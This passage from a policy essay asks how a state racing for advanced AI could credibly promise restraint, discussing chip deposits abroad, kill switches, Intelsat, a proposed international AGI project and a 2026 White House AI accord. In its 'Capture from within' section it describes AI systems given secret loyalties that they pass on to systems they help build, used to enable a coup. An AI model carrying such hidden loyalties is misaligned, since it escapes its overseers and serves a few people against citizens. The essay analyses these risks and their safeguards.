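Patell and Guest also describe schemes that would require far greater sacrifices from the United States, and they think Washington would be very unlikely to accept them today. In one, the United States would give up control of something valuable and lose it if it attacked. They prefer computer chips to money for this purpose, because AI might make money plentiful and an aggressive government could wait until it got its deposit back. The United States could install many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

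A dominant state might take the chips back. But it would have to overpower its main victim and the host country at the same moment, before anyone in the host country could destroy the chips. That is harder than attacking the victim alone. The scheme also needs a host that the United States trusts with its chips and China trusts to destroy them.

In another scheme, evidence of an American first strike would automatically shut down important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany invoked this rule in 2025 and the sanctions returned on schedule, but Russia and China called them invalid. So even an automatic penalty can depend on people willing to apply it. A switch inside a data centre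 would avoid that problem, but an enemy could try to trigger it with false evidence, and the owner could secretly build a second data centre without one.

### When the rival isn't sure

Patell and Guest conclude that a promise of restraint is hardest to make credible when a rival is sure both that the United States will win and that Washington wants to trample it. Making the promise credible may then take major technical breakthroughs as well as a great deal of policy work. Real governments are less certain. China might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that an American government would use it to destroy the Chinese state. China might also expect to catch up, in which case the promise has to last only until then.

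If defeat is ten times as bad as war, as assumed earlier, the rival can accept up to a 10% chance of defeat. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it will prefer peace only if it thinks the chance that America will abuse that advantage is no more than 10%. If it thinks the chance of such an advantage is only 25%, it can put the chance of abuse as high as 40% and still prefer peace.

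This is encouraging for anyone who wants to prevent a war, but awkward for some advocates of racing. The case for racing is strongest if the winner takes everything, but then nobody would believe the winner's promises. If a decisive advantage is unlikely, a state can make believable promises, but it has less reason to race.

### Sharing the project

A state could avoid having to promise so much by sharing control with other countries from the start. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar use as their model Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and the money to build the network alone, but it chose to share it, mainly to win influence in poorer countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed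 an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and, under the original terms, could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. They also agreed to negotiate new terms later, knowing that these would probably be worse for them. The new terms took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took the management away from an American company.

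Intelsat is good evidence that a leading state will sometimes promise to give up control and then do it. But the United States gave up control only of telephone and television links, and its military had its own satellites. American negotiators also expected their technical lead to shrink, so they were trading away influence they would have lost anyway. A country that expected its AI lead to grow would have more reason to keep control. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether anyone could enforce a similar agreement on AI after one member gained a decisive advantage.

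In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he calls work in progress, MacAskill proposes how a state might bind itself before it wins. The United States would have 52% of the votes in a project with eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold only part of the encrypted AI model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt it.

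These locks are more like a foreclosure guarantee than a promise, since an American president would need the consent of at least five other governments to seize the system. Dividing the file also avoids giving every member a dangerous system of its own. The weak point is that the project has to decrypt the model somewhere to use it, and half of the computers would be on American soil.

The arrangement protects the founders much better than everyone else. Countries outside the project that agreed to stop training the most advanced models would get cheap access to AI, a share of the equity and a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. For Indonesia, that commitment would again be a promise from powerful foreigners. Nine governments may be less likely than one to choose conquest, but the colonial powers cooperated to divide Africa. MacAskill admits that the membership is unrepresentative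 and unjust to most people, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any international control.

### Capture from within

All these schemes treat a state as if it were one person. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country, including a democracy. Coup plotters have usually needed many soldiers and officials to obey them, and some would refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader could do that work instead. Someone inside an AI company could also give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to the ones they help build. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan the coup.

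A successful coup would be the most extreme case of the type shift problem, because it would also remove the voters and judges who might have held the government to its promise. A rival would therefore have to ask whether the government was sincere and whether it could keep control of its own AI.

Several safeguards would protect both citizens and foreigners. If military AI refused unlawful orders, it would be less useful to a plotter at home or an aggressor abroad. Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and the government could buy from several companies so that none became indispensable. Putting all advanced AI into one project would weaken the last safeguard. MacAskill accepts that a single project could make abuses of power easier, but he thinks a coalition would be safer than one country because each member would insist on checks against the others.

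### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring their models, having an internal team check the monitoring, working with an outside auditor, and having an independent board committee oversee everything. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

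The accord is a very weak signal to other countries. The companies staked some reputation on it and will pay for staff and audits, but a company that meant to cut corners could sign just as easily. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies promised no deposit or penalty and gave up no capabilities.

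Above all, the accord concerns the companies' conduct, not the government's. The companies agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That wording would not rule out a cyberattack ordered by the government, because the attack would be intended.

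The accord's stated purpose was to build trust with customers and the public, so it would be unfair to judge it only as a promise to foreigners. By that standard it has made some progress. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law. Auditors who already know how to inspect these systems could be useful later if the government ever wanted to prove something to Beijing.

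### Is it still self-defence?

Suppose an advocate of racing sincerely wants only to keep her country from being dominated, but her government has no reliable way to stop itself, or a later government, from using victory for more than that.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a similar problem in 1986. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to do it and could finish on time, but if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it. Jackson and Pargetter thought he should refuse, because he should consider what he would actually do. Critics reply that this treats his laziness as an excuse. That reply has some force against the professor, who could simply do the work, but much less against a government, which cannot make its successors behave. A government deciding whether to race should therefore count the harm that later leaders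 would probably do with a victory, even if it would never do such harm itself.

It also matters whether the government is unable to bind itself or unwilling to. Congress could require that it approve any first strike, and the government could make military AI follow a rule about sovereignty. Neither limit would give up any power that defence needs. A government might refuse them for ordinary reasons, since presidents of both parties have guarded their freedom to use force. But it can't expect Beijing to assume the most innocent explanation when American officials wouldn't assume it about China.

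A government that had taken every reasonable step might still fail to convince its rivals. It could truthfully say that it was racing in self-defence, but its intentions would not protect other countries. They could reasonably treat its project as a threat, just as the advocate would treat a Chinese project that came with the same assurances.

A state that cannot bind itself may still claim self-defence for keeping up with a rival, because others can resist a country that has no monopoly, but not for trying to gain power over everyone. If it believes that some state will inevitably gain that power, it has to argue that its own rule would be the lesser evil, taking into account what its successors might do, and it owes that argument to the people it would rule.
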